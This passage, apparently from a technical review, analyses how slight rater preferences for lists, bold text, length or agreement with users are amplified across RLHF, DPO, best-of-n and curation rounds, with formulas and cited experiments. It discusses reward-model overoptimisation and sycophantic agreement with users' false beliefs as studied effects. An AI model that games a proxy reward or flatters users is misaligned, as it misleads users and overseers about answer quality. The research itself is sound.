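The covariance and Z, the average of exp(R/β), are both computed over answers from the starting policy. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when answers that show it tend to have larger values of exp(R/β). In principle, a developer can therefore predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common before training, by sampling answers from the current model and scoring them.

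For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average weight of answers with the trait and m₀ the average weight of those without it. In the main example m₁ is 7.4, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.64. The change is 0.09 × 6.4 / 1.64, or 35 percentage points, which again takes lists from 10 to 45 percent.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half the answers have the trait and zero when all or none of them do, so one round barely changes the share of lists in a policy that almost never uses them. With the same 55:45 preference and β at 0.1, the odds increase by the same factor whatever the starting share. A share of 0.1 percent rises to 0.7 percent, which few people would notice, while a share of 1 percent rises to 7 percent and a share of 50 percent rises to 88 percent.

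The same thing happens within a round as the optimisation gets stronger. Write s for 1/β. Shapira and colleagues show that the average of g grows with s at a rate equal to the covariance of g and R under the policy reached so far. With a constant bonus b, this gives

dp/ds = b p(1 − p)

This is the equation for logistic growth, so the share rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off near 100 percent. A developer who tests a weakly optimised policy and finds almost no change in a rare trait has therefore learned little about what stronger optimisation would do.

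If the starting policy corrects a user's false belief nearly every time, the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is hardly any agreement to amplify. The risk is greatest on questions where the model already agrees with the user in some samples and corrects them in others.

When the optimisation is weak, the exponential is nearly a straight line, and the change in p is roughly p(1 − p) times the average reward gap, divided by β. For a 51:49 preference and β at 0.1, this approximation gives a new p of 13.6 percent, close to the exact 14.2. For a 55:45 preference it gives 28 percent instead of 45, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect. It is still useful for finding the direction under weak optimisation, where a trait spreads if its answers have the higher average reward.

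### Rare high-scoring answers

Under strong optimisation, average reward can be a poor guide to whether a trait will spread, because the exponential weights give a few answers with very high rewards a large influence. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which the trait has the higher average reward and spreads at first, but declines as optimisation gets stronger.

When β is low, a few excellent plain answers can reduce the share of lists even if lists have a higher average reward. Suppose every list has a reward of 0.2, while 99 percent of plain answers have a reward of 0 and 1 percent have a reward of 1, which means that they beat ordinary plain answers 73 percent of the time. The average reward is then much higher for lists, at 0.2, than for plain answers, at 0.01. If lists start at 10 percent of all answers, training with β at 0.5 raises their share to 13 percent. With β at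 0.1, their share falls to 0.4 percent, because each excellent plain answer has a weight of about 22,000, compared with 7.4 for a list.

The reversal depends on there being no outstanding answers among the lists. If one list in a hundred were just as good in content, it would also get the bonus, and lists would end up at about 45 percent again. Under strong optimisation, a trait's spread therefore depends on whether it appears among the very best answers. Even a trait that lowers the average reward can spread if a few answers with it score extremely well. When Shapira and colleagues plotted the rewards of agreeing and correcting answers for three randomly chosen prompts, the distributions were skewed to different degrees, so a developer can't assume that their upper ends will cancel out.

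### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n has no β, and its strength depends on n. For each answer y, let U(y) be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher. If y is one of the n draws, it wins when the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability U(y)^(n − 1). Any of the n draws could be the winner, and Shapira and colleagues obtain

change in the average of g = n Cov(g, U^(n − 1))

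This is exact if there are no ties, whereas the formula for reinforcement learning holds only at an optimum that training may not reach.

Because U depends only on the order of the scores, doubling all the rewards has no effect on it. The effect of a 0.2 bonus depends on how much the answers otherwise differ. Suppose a policy uses lists in 10 percent of its answers and n is 10. If all the answers were equally good, an answer with a list would win whenever at least one of the ten had a list, which happens 65 percent of the time. If quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, five times the bonus, answers with lists win about 13 percent of the time. Raising n to 30 adds about one percentage point. Thirty was the top of the Llama 3 team's usual range, so a slight preference for lists would have had a modest effect at this step if the answers varied that much.

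Best-of-n selection also stays close to the starting policy. The standard formula for its KL divergence from that policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 for n = 10. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is still only about 10. They found that reinforcement learning had a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for similar gains, and they advise against comparing the two methods by KL alone.

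Shapira and colleagues used best-of-n to test whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change. They split the factual questions from their reward measurements by whether the reward model had given the higher average score to answers that agreed with the user or to answers that corrected the user. They then drew answers from a different model, an SFT version of Llama 3, used the same reward model to pick the best of n, and counted how often the winner agreed with the user. As n grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less common on the others.

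Using the same reward model to form the groups and pick the winners makes some success likely. But the gaps came from answers that a model wrote under instructions to agree or to correct, and the average gap still predicted the direction when selecting among answers that another model wrote without such instructions. It continued to do so as selection became stronger, although the theory guarantees this only for weak optimisation, so rare high-scoring answers don't seem to have reversed the overall trend in either group. Shapira and colleagues also found that a version of the SFT model trained further by reinforcement learning agreed with users more often than the SFT model did. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence, since the additional training could have changed the model in other ways.

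### Rater bias and overoptimisation

All of this growth can occur even if the reward model predicts the raters' preferences perfectly. Overoptimisation, by contrast, comes from the reward model's errors in predicting those preferences. The two are easy to confuse because both get worse as optimisation gets stronger.

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of overoptimisation in 2022. Human comparisons were too expensive, so they replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold scores rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

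For best-of-n, they found that the gold score followed a simple curve. If D is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and c are constants that depend on the reward model, then

gold score = D(a − cD)

The score peaks when D is a/(2c) and returns to its starting value when D is twice that, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The curve for reinforcement learning has the same general shape, with ln D in place of the last D. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's choices in place of the gold score.

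In these experiments the gold model's scores are correct by definition. If the gold model had been biased towards lists, a policy that filled its answers with lists would have earned a higher gold score, and the researchers would have counted this as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup does not capture the additional overoptimisation that arises when labellers choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

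The same trait can involve both rater bias and reward model error. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns that longer is always better because longer answers win throughout its training data. Raters may well have a mild bias towards length, which the reward model learns correctly. But they would reject a twenty-page answer, so if the reward model scores one highly, that is its own error.

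Remedies for overoptimisation can leave a rater bias untouched. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, to imitate disagreement among annotators. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required β at 0.2, which reduced performance. With five reward models and the lowest of their scores as the reward, β at 0.01 was enough, because a mistake made by only some of the models no longer raised the reward. If the raters liked lists, however, all five models would learn a bonus for lists, and the lowest score would still include it. For a 55:45 preference and a starting share of 10 percent, lists reach 23 percent at the optimum with β at 0.2, and practically 100 percent with the β of 0.01 that the ensemble permits.

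Limits on the KL divergence have a similar weakness. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of data. In their theory, the achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K, the permitted KL divergence, and ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score followed the square root of ln M closely, although ln M itself fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. The practical advice is to let K grow with the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt, which is 5.7 for 300 comparisons.

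A trait can spread widely with a much smaller KL divergence. Raising the share of answers that contain a list from 10 to 45 percent, with everything else unchanged, takes a divergence of only 0.41, and raising it to 100 percent takes 2.3. A developer can therefore stay within a limit that prevents overoptimisation and still end up with a list in every answer.

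## When the effect adds up over rounds and when it stops

In the idealised example, one round of training with β at 0.1 raises the share of answers with lists from 10 to 45 percent. The result of the next round depends mostly on its reference policy. The second round raises the share above 45 percent if the developers switch to the newest policy as the reference, but ends at 45 percent again if they keep the original SFT model.

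### Fixed and moving reference policies

Training to the optimum adds b/β to the reference policy's log-odds of writing a list, where b is the reward bonus for lists. Suppose each policy becomes the reference for the next round, and raters still choose the list in 55 percent of mixed pairs. A reward model fitted to the new comparisons then gives lists the same bonus of 0.2, and the shifts add up. After t rounds,

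log-odds of a list = starting log-odds + t × b/β

Each round multiplies the odds by 7.4, so they rise from 0.11 to 0.83, then 6.1, then 46. The table shows these odds as shares and also includes a weaker preference.

| Rounds | Fixed reference, w = 0.55 | Moving reference, w = 0.55 | Moving reference, w = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 14% |
| 2 | 45% | 86% | 20% |
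| 3 | 45% | 98% | 27% |
| 5 | 45% | over 99.9% | 45% |
| 10 | 45% | over 99.9% | 86% |

A 51:49 preference takes about five times as many rounds as a 55:45 preference to reach the same share. It is also hard to detect, because the standard error with 1,000 mixed pairs is 1.6 percentage points. A developer could easily miss a preference that would lead to lists in 86 percent of answers after ten rounds.

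With a fixed reference, the share stays at 45 percent because the optimum depends only on the rewards and the reference policy. Training can start from the original weights or from last round's without changing the result, as long as it reaches the optimum. If each round stops early, continuing from the last weights brings the policy closer to 45 percent but not past it. The effect can still be large with a fixed reference. With β at 0.02, the first round alone raises the share of lists above 99.9 percent.

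*TPMM-DPO* (2026) says that iterative DPO typically uses a moving reference, where the policy from one round becomes the reference for the next, and warns that errors in that policy then carry over into the next round's objective. *DRIFT* (2025) reports two iterations of DPO with β at 0.1, each starting from the previous checkpoint. The table gives 86 percent for these settings if that checkpoint was also the reference. However, each iteration made only one pass through its data, so training may have stopped well short of the optimum.

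Developers have good reasons to update the reference model. Late in training, raters may prefer answers that the original model would almost never write, and the penalty for making such answers likely can become very large. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) updates the reference for this reason. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) treats the penalty as a source of error because it keeps the policy away from what raters prefer. It proves that repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest solution leads to the policy that would be optimal with no penalty. If raters prefer a list to an equally good answer without one 55% of the time, that policy always writes a list.

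A developer can also move the reference part of the way. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse references that mix the newest policy with a fixed one. The mixing happens on the log scale, with weight α on the newest policy, so α = 0 is a fixed reference and α = 1 a fully moving one. In the running example, the log-odds L stop changing when

L = αL + (1 − α)L₀ + b/β

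where L₀ is the starting value. Solving for L gives a total shift of b/(β(1 − α)), which is what 1/(1 − α) rounds with a fully moving reference would produce. With α at 0.5, lists therefore settle at 86 percent. With α at 0.9, even the 51:49 preference gets there.

Chen and colleagues prove the general pattern for identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO. If raters' preferences form a consistent enough ranking, a policy trained with a fully moving reference eventually puts all its probability on the top answer. With a partly fixed reference, the policy levels off, but it ends closer to that extreme when α is larger, when the KL penalty is weaker or when more of the comparisons come from the newest policy. They also ran their equations on 4,924 sets of preferences among four answers, built from human ratings in the public HelpSteer data. The variety of the policy's answers fell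 close to zero as α rose or the penalty weakened. In another 118 sets, the preferences ran in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and the policy often kept oscillating. They trained no language model in these runs, so the results leave out the imperfections of actual training.

Restarting from the original weights does not help if developers train the new SFT model entirely on the last policy's answers. That SFT model writes lists 45 percent of the time, and using it as the reference has the same effect as using a moving reference. If half of the SFT data is human-written and 10 percent of those human examples contain lists, the share of answers with lists still reaches 74 percent in the second round and levels off at about 88 percent in later rounds. Even when 90 percent of the data is human-written, the share settles at 56 percent, because optimisation with β at 0.1 is strong enough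 to magnify whatever tendency to write lists the SFT model has inherited.

Direct tests of restarting broadly support this account. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated DPO amplified traits when both the weights and the reference model came from the previous cycle, but mostly not when every cycle restarted from the initial model.

### Training on the answers that people pick

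Some models learn from human choices without a reward model or a KL penalty. The image generator Midjourney, for example, shows a user four pictures for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public data set JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and developers can train new models on it. Training a model on the outputs people picked from the previous one is called curation.

The simplest version uses pairs. Let q be the share of answers with lists. Both answers in a pair contain lists with probability q², and then the picked answer certainly has one. The pair is mixed with probability 2q(1 − q), and the list wins with probability w. If the next model reproduces the picked answers exactly, its share is

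q′ = q² + 2q(1 − q)w = q + q(1 − q)(2w − 1)

With w = 0.55, this becomes q + 0.1q(1 − q). The first round raises the share of answers with lists from 10 to 10.9 percent, and ten rounds raise it to 23 percent. Growth is fastest when half the answers have lists, at 2.5 percentage points a round, and slows as plain answers become rare. The share takes about 44 rounds to climb from 10 to 90 percent, or about 220 rounds if the preference is only 51:49.

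Each round of curation from pairs adds only about 0.1 to the log-odds of a list, half the reward gap. A round of reinforcement learning with β at 0.1 adds 2.0, about as much as 20 rounds of curation. But curation has no penalty to stop it, so any steady preference for lists, however slight, will eventually lead the policy to produce almost nothing else.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove this for rewards of any kind. In their model, a person sees K outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to exp(R), which for K = 2 is the Bradley-Terry model. Writing V for exp(R), they show that

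average V next round ≥ average V now + ((K − 1)/K) × variance of V / maximum of V

The average reward rises faster when the outputs differ more in reward. With a single trait, the variance in reward is proportional to q(1 − q), the same factor as in the recursion for pairs. In the running example, the actual gain is only about a tenth larger than the lower bound.

The average reward keeps rising until all remaining outputs have the same reward. By then, the policy produces only the highest-reward outputs that the original model could produce, in the same proportions relative to each other as before. Even answers that raters liked only slightly less have disappeared.

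When the number of candidates K is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(R), apart from a common factor. After t rounds the multiplier is exp(tR), the same as at the optimum of a single RLHF run with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of picking from many candidates are therefore equivalent to one run with β = 0.1, and they raise the share of lists from 10 to 45 percent. This is about twice as fast as picking from pairs, as expected from the factor (K − 1)/K, which is 1/2 for pairs and close to 1 for large K.

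Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 pictures, kept 2,500 through simulated choices and retrained the model. When the reward was five times a classifier's estimated probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. This reward represents an overwhelming preference rather than a slight one, because a reward gap of 5 on the Bradley-Terry scale means that a clear aeroplane beats a clear non-aeroplane 99.3 percent of the time.

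A subtler experiment rewarded pictures that the classifier was confident about. The reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal over the rounds. When the researchers then made real pictures two thirds of each round's training data, the proportions stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose at first and then levelled off.

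### How much reference data holds a trait in place

The real pictures in that experiment are an example of reference data, which comes from outside the loop and enters the training set every round. The recursion for pairs can show how much of it a slight bias calls for. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result. It assumes that 10 percent of the reference answers have lists, as in the original policy. If f is the share of reference data in each round, then

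q′ = (1 − f) × (q + 0.1q(1 − q)) + f × 0.1

The trait stops growing when q′ = q, which means that

f(q − 0.1) = (1 − f) × 0.1q(1 − q)

The left side is the pull of the reference data back towards 10 percent, and the right side is the push from the raters. When half of the data is reference data, the equation simplifies to q² + 9q − 1 = 0, so q = 0.11. When a tenth is reference data, it becomes 9q² + q − 1 = 0, so q = 0.28. When a hundredth is, it becomes 99q² − 89q − 1 = 0, so q = 0.91. The table also includes results for a 51:49 preference.

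| Reference data in each round | Final share, w = 0.51 | Final share, w = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.2% | 11% |
| 10% | 12% | 28% |
| 1% | 58% | 91% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

While lists are rare, each round of picking multiplies their share by almost 1.1, and mixing in a fraction f of reference data multiplies it by 1 − f. These effects cancel when f is about 9 percent. With more reference data than that, a rare trait stays close to its level in the reference data, and with much less it takes over, which is why a tenth and a hundredth give such different results. For a 51:49 preference, the threshold is about 2 percent.

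Published guarantees require much more reference data because they must also hold for strong preferences. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the policy stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference if reference data make up more than 1 − 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates compared. This threshold is half for pairs and three quarters for four candidates. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, allow for raters who differ and make random errors. They prove that, above the same threshold, the loop has a single resting point and the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

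Zhao and colleagues show that without reference data, a small change in the rewards can completely change the outcome. In the running example, lists eventually take over if w is 0.51 and disappear if w is 0.49. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) find that enough reference data also leads to a single stable outcome when the raters' tastes change.

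Reference data helps only to the extent that it is free of the trait. If developers collect it from websites where people post chatbot answers, lists will become more common in the data as they become more common in the policy's outputs, and the level at which the policy settles will rise too.

### Retraining on a model's own outputs

A loop can also amplify a trait without any raters. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that retrain on a mixture of human examples and earlier models' outputs. In a hypothetical example, photographs show women in healthcare who could be either doctors or nurses, with no visual clue to tell which, and two thirds are labeled "nurse". A model that always gives the most likely label will label every new photograph of this kind "nurse", so the next training set will contain a higher proportion of "nurse" labels. If the model instead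 assigns "nurse" at random two thirds of the time, the proportion stays the same.

Their condition for stability is that a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. More exactly, the average level of a trait in the outputs must be within δ of its level in the training data, whatever data the model trains on. If every round adds m human examples and k model outputs, and δ does not grow as the data set grows, then the trait always stays within

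((m + k)/m) × δ

of its level in the human data, no matter how many rounds follow. When four fifths of new examples come from the model, the limit is 5δ. When half do, it is 2δ.

Taori and Hashimoto first tested this with an image classifier whose training data was half dog pictures. Its predictions closely matched the training proportions. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models supplied four fifths of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they supplied half.

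A model that labels the people and objects in photographs was much less stable. For activities in which women made up about 70 percent of the people in the data, the initial model predicted women about 90 percent of the time. After 16 rounds, that figure was 97 percent when four fifths of the labels came from the model and 95 percent when half did. Most of the exaggeration was present before any feedback, and feedback then brought the predictions close to 100 percent. The formula could not have ruled this out even with half human labels. The initial error δ was 20 points, so the formula allowed an error of up to 2δ, or 40 points, while the gap between 70 percent and 100 is only 30.

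For text, Taori and Hashimoto retrained GPT-2, an early language model, and compared two ways of generating sentences. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the likelier candidates, so its outputs resemble samples from the model's distribution. Beam search looks for the most probable sentence. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per output, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The rise with beam search exceeded the predicted limit. They had estimated δ from the initial model alone, and beam search is not guaranteed to stay within that estimate.

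Training GPT-2 for five times as long stabilised beam search, because the model nearly memorised its examples and so reproduced their proportions. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. However, the model became far worse at predicting new text and copied a quarter of its five-word sequences from the training data.

Chatbots usually generate text by sampling, so imitating their own answers should not by itself amplify a trait much. Roe and colleagues found that it mostly left traits unchanged or weakened them. Preference training breaks the stability condition by design, because the picked answers are meant to differ from a random sample. In the curation example, one round of picking adds at most 2.5 percentage points to the share of lists, so δ is 0.025. When reference data makes up a tenth of the training data, the formula limits the share of lists to 25 points above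 its level in the reference data, and the share actually settles 18 points above that level. When reference data makes up a hundredth, the limit is 250 points, which has no effect because a share can't rise by more than 100 points.

### Raters with opposite tastes

A 55:45 split in favor of lists can arise because every rater leans slightly towards them, or because 55 percent of raters always pick a list and 45 percent always avoid one. With pairs, both cases have the same result, since only the overall win probability enters the recursion. With more candidates, a divided group of raters can stop the growth.

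If each rater sees many candidate answers, they nearly always include both lists and plain answers. Raters who prefer lists then make 55 percent of the picks, and the policy's share of lists stays at 55 percent. With four candidates it settles at 59 percent, and with three at 65 percent. Plain answers survive only if the minority who prefer them make up more than 1/K of the raters, where K is the number of candidates. Suppose plain answers have become rare, with a share p. The chance that one appears among K candidates is about Kp, and only the minority picks it. If the minority makes up a share m of the raters, the share of plain answers in the next round is about mKp, which is larger than p only if m is larger than 1/K. With pairs, the minority would have to be more than half of the raters, which is impossible, so plain answers disappear.

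Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, prove more generally that when there are many candidates and two camps favour clearly different outputs, the policy settles on a mixture close to the camps' shares. They also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with simulated raters who favoured different classes. They measured the variety of classes by entropy, which is zero when every picture belongs to the same class. Entropy ended at 1.10 with evenly divided raters, 0.79 with a 60:40 split and 0.04 with a 70:30 split, which is about the same as with a single preference. Disagreement between raters therefore preserved variety when the camps were similar in size, but not when the minority was 30 percent.

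This limit also requires each rater's picks to enter the training data directly. A single reward model trained on both groups' comparisons gives lists the average bonus of 0.2, and the policy moves towards lists as if every rater slightly preferred them.

Raters can also disagree because some are hostile. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's site. They show that genuine users' average reward keeps rising if their tastes are positively correlated with those of the paid raters, but may stall or oscillate if the tastes conflict. Adding real data alone does not solve this problem.

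### Mixed pairs, tired raters and lost quality

Growth also stops when mixed pairs, in which only one answer has a list, become rare. Once lists appear in 98 percent of answers, only 4 percent of random pairs are mixed, so a reward model trained only on new comparisons gets little data about lists. This happens too late to keep lists at a moderate level. It also does not reverse the growth, because with a moving reference, a reward model that gives lists no bonus leaves them at 98 percent.

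A trait can also fail to grow because it appears in too few mixed pairs. If raters prefer the response with an unusual word 55% of the time, but the word occurs in only 20 mixed pairs, it has a one in four chance of losing more of them than it wins. The reward model will then learn to penalize the word. Whether a rare trait grows may therefore depend on luck in the early rounds.

Raters may also grow tired of a trait, as Roe and colleagues suggest users might at extreme levels. Suppose w is 0.55 when lists have a 10 percent share, and falls by 0.01 for every ten percentage points the share gains. Raters are then indifferent when the share is 60 percent. With a moving reference and β at 0.1, the share goes from 10 to 45 to 60 percent and stays there. With β at 0.02, each round overshoots, and the share goes from 10 to nearly 100 percent, then to 46, 94 and 2. Tired raters therefore stabilise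 the loop only if each round changes the share gradually enough for their preferences to keep up. They must also have seen enough of the model's answers to tire of them, which newly hired annotators have not.

A loss of quality can stop the growth at once, because raters see it in the answers they are comparing. If turning an explanation into bullets lowers its quality by 0.3, the raters' bonus of 0.2 for lists still leaves the list 0.1 behind, and it wins only 47.5 percent of the time. Training then makes lists rarer on that prompt. If lists do no harm on 70 percent of prompts and lower quality by 0.3 on the rest, repeated rounds with a moving reference lead to lists only on the first 70 percent, provided that the reward model can recognise the damage.

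Roe and colleagues saw quality fall in many of their runs where traits grew, and one model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis. Lower quality could not have stopped the traits from growing in their DPO runs, because the training always treated the newer model's answer as preferred, whatever its quality.

For traits that come in degrees, such as length, the effect stops when raters think more of the trait would make an answer worse. Suppose raters slightly prefer a longer answer up to 400 words and a shorter one beyond that. Repeated rounds will then bring nearly every answer close to 400 words, but no further, as long as new comparisons keep correcting the reward model. But if raters get used to the model's longer answers and always prefer one slightly longer than they are used to, answers will keep getting longer.

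## Experiments that train over several rounds

Researchers have rarely run the whole loop on a language model while counting how often a trait appears. Most published runs last only a few rounds, and a model usually replaces the human raters. The runs differ in what carries over from one round to the next, so they can still test parts of the theory.

### Three rounds against a biased reward model

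Zhang and colleagues found the clearest growth in bias. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy against a reward model that they had biased towards bold text and lists by adding matched pairs to its training data. On separate matched pairs, the reward model scored the bold version higher 83 percent of the time and the list version higher 80 percent of the time. The researchers started the policy from an SFT model that used lists in 27 percent of its answers and almost never used bold text, rather than from Meta's own chat version, which already used both formats heavily.

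In each of three rounds, the policy wrote five answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The reward model ranked the answers, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst of them, with β at 0.1. The updated policy then wrote the next round's answers and served as the reference for that round. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained another copy by offline DPO, in which the SFT model answered all 60,000 prompts before any training began. They trained a third copy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm in which the policy keeps generating new answers as it changes.

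| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

After one round, the iterative model had about as much bias as the offline model, although it had trained on a third as many prompts. The theory predicts roughly this, because tripling the number of prompts doesn't change the optimum if the rewards and the reference stay the same. Over the next two rounds, each with a new reference, the share of answers with bold text rose from around 4 percent to 27 percent.

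The later rounds still added less than the first. On the log-odds scale, offline DPO raised bold text by 2.5 and lists by 0.8, and the first iterative round must have raised them by roughly as much. If every round had added the same amounts, bold text would have reached 86 percent and lists 80 percent. One likely reason they fell short is that prompts differ. Lists may soon have appeared in nearly all answers to questions that suit them, while the reward model still scored plain text higher for questions with a one-word answer. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, also found that growth was fast in early rounds and weakened later, and that answer quality fell.

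Unlike offline DPO, iterative DPO trains on fresh answers and updates its reference model, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. The PPO run suggests that fresh answers matter, since it had no separate rounds and still brought bold text to 22.7 percent. But its KL coefficient started at only 0.01, so the weaker penalty may explain part of that result.

The extra formatting had no obvious downside. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model, the iterative policy's win rate rose from 10.2 percent to 20.7, 28.3 and then 33.1 percent. These figures are adjusted for length but not for bold text, which GPT-4 Turbo preferred in nearly nine out of ten matched pairs, so formatting may account for some of the gain.

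A bias can also grow large without being planted. Zhang and colleagues tested a published model that other researchers had trained from the same SFT model with the same code and settings, but with a reward model trained on a larger set of ordinary comparisons. The published model used bold text in 41.5 percent of its answers and lists in 48.7 percent.

The experiment is a poor guide to how slight biases grow. The reward model was in effect the only rater, and it favored bold text far more consistently than people who choose it 55% of the time. Nobody retrained the reward model between rounds, so the experiment also leaves out the new comparisons that are the usual reason for training in rounds.

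### Four rounds with fresh comparisons

Wolf and colleagues did collect fresh comparisons, and their results look more reassuring. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters, like the gold model in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. In each of four rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers fitted a much smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, to these comparisons, then used PPO to optimise the policy against the smaller model. They repeated almost every set-up with eight random seeds.

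In the first round, the gold model's score for the policy collapsed as the policy moved far from the SFT model, falling below zero at a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the SFT model kept a positive score even at that distance. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the gold scores had also narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

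The outcome depended on what the researchers carried over:

| Carried over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest only, a sample from every round, or all | Using all worked best |
| Reward models | Newest only, an ensemble, or averaged weights | Little difference |
| Policy weights | Last policy, a point part of the way to it, or the SFT model | The SFT model worked best |

Keeping all the comparisons gave the fourth reward model 4,000 instead of 1,000. The combined reward models did better at the larger size, and by the fourth round the ensembles came close to the results from pooled comparisons.

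Starting each round from the last policy worked worst. Policies trained this way overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that sampled comparisons in the same way but restarted from the SFT model improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety, since a policy that has trained for too long leaves later rounds with few distinct responses to compare. Starting from a point between the SFT model and the last policy led to steady gains on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

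### Corrected errors and shared tastes

These results are compatible with the growth that Zhang and colleagues saw, because the two groups measured different things. Wolf and colleagues counted a higher gold score as success and did not count lists or track any other trait. As in the earlier gold-model experiments, a policy that matched the gold model's own biases would therefore have seemed to improve.

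A reward model's bonus for a trait has two parts:

learned bonus = the raters' own bonus + the reward model's error

Collecting new comparisons reduces the reward model's error but not the raters' bias. Suppose raters prefer lists 55:45, which corresponds to a reward bonus of 0.2, but an unlucky sample leads the first reward model to give lists a bonus of 1.4. With β at 0.5, one round of training raises the share of lists from 10 to 65 percent. Raters then compare many new pairs that each contain one list, and they still choose the list only 55 percent of the time, so the second reward model's bonus falls to about 0.2.

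If the developers restart from the SFT model and keep it as the reference, the second round ends with lists in 14 percent of answers. Restarting removes the effect of the error, but the share still ends above 10 percent because the raters really do like lists. If the last policy becomes the reference instead, the share rises from 65 to 73 percent, even though the error is gone. This is one way a policy can fail to recover from an early error.

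Restarting would not have kept a taste for lists mild in Wolf and colleagues' runs. They set β to 0.0001, a penalty so weak that even a bonus of 0.2 would put a list in practically every answer if training reached the optimum. Only the limited training time could have prevented that.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives an example of such a shared taste, in which a change in the raters' state raises how often they choose one kind of response from 50 to 53 percent. This could happen if three in ten ratings came from people whose state raised their preference by ten percentage points. The resulting bonus is 0.12, and pooling comparisons from several rounds would not remove it. The paper also cites evidence from other kinds of machine learning that more data does not reliably prevent a model from amplifying a bias.

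Wolf and colleagues call the ideal end point of these rounds a stable reward model. If developers optimised a policy against it and then refitted it to comparisons of that policy's answers, they would get the same reward model back. The rounds may never reach this point, because a small change in the rewards can change the policy greatly. Even if they did, the reward model could still reflect its raters' tastes, because refitting only requires it to agree with the raters.

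### Answers that grow longer

Researchers have followed length from round to round more often than any other trait. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model that rated its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and examples of grading. In each of two DPO rounds, the model then wrote four answers to every prompt and graded each answer three times on a scale up to five. DPO trained it on the answers with the highest and lowest average grades, with β set to 0.1. Each round continued from the previous round's weights.

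The average answer to an AlpacaEval prompt grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 after one round and 2,552 after two. Length increased by 42 percent in the first round and 64 percent in the second, although the second round also used more training pairs (6,942, compared with 3,964).

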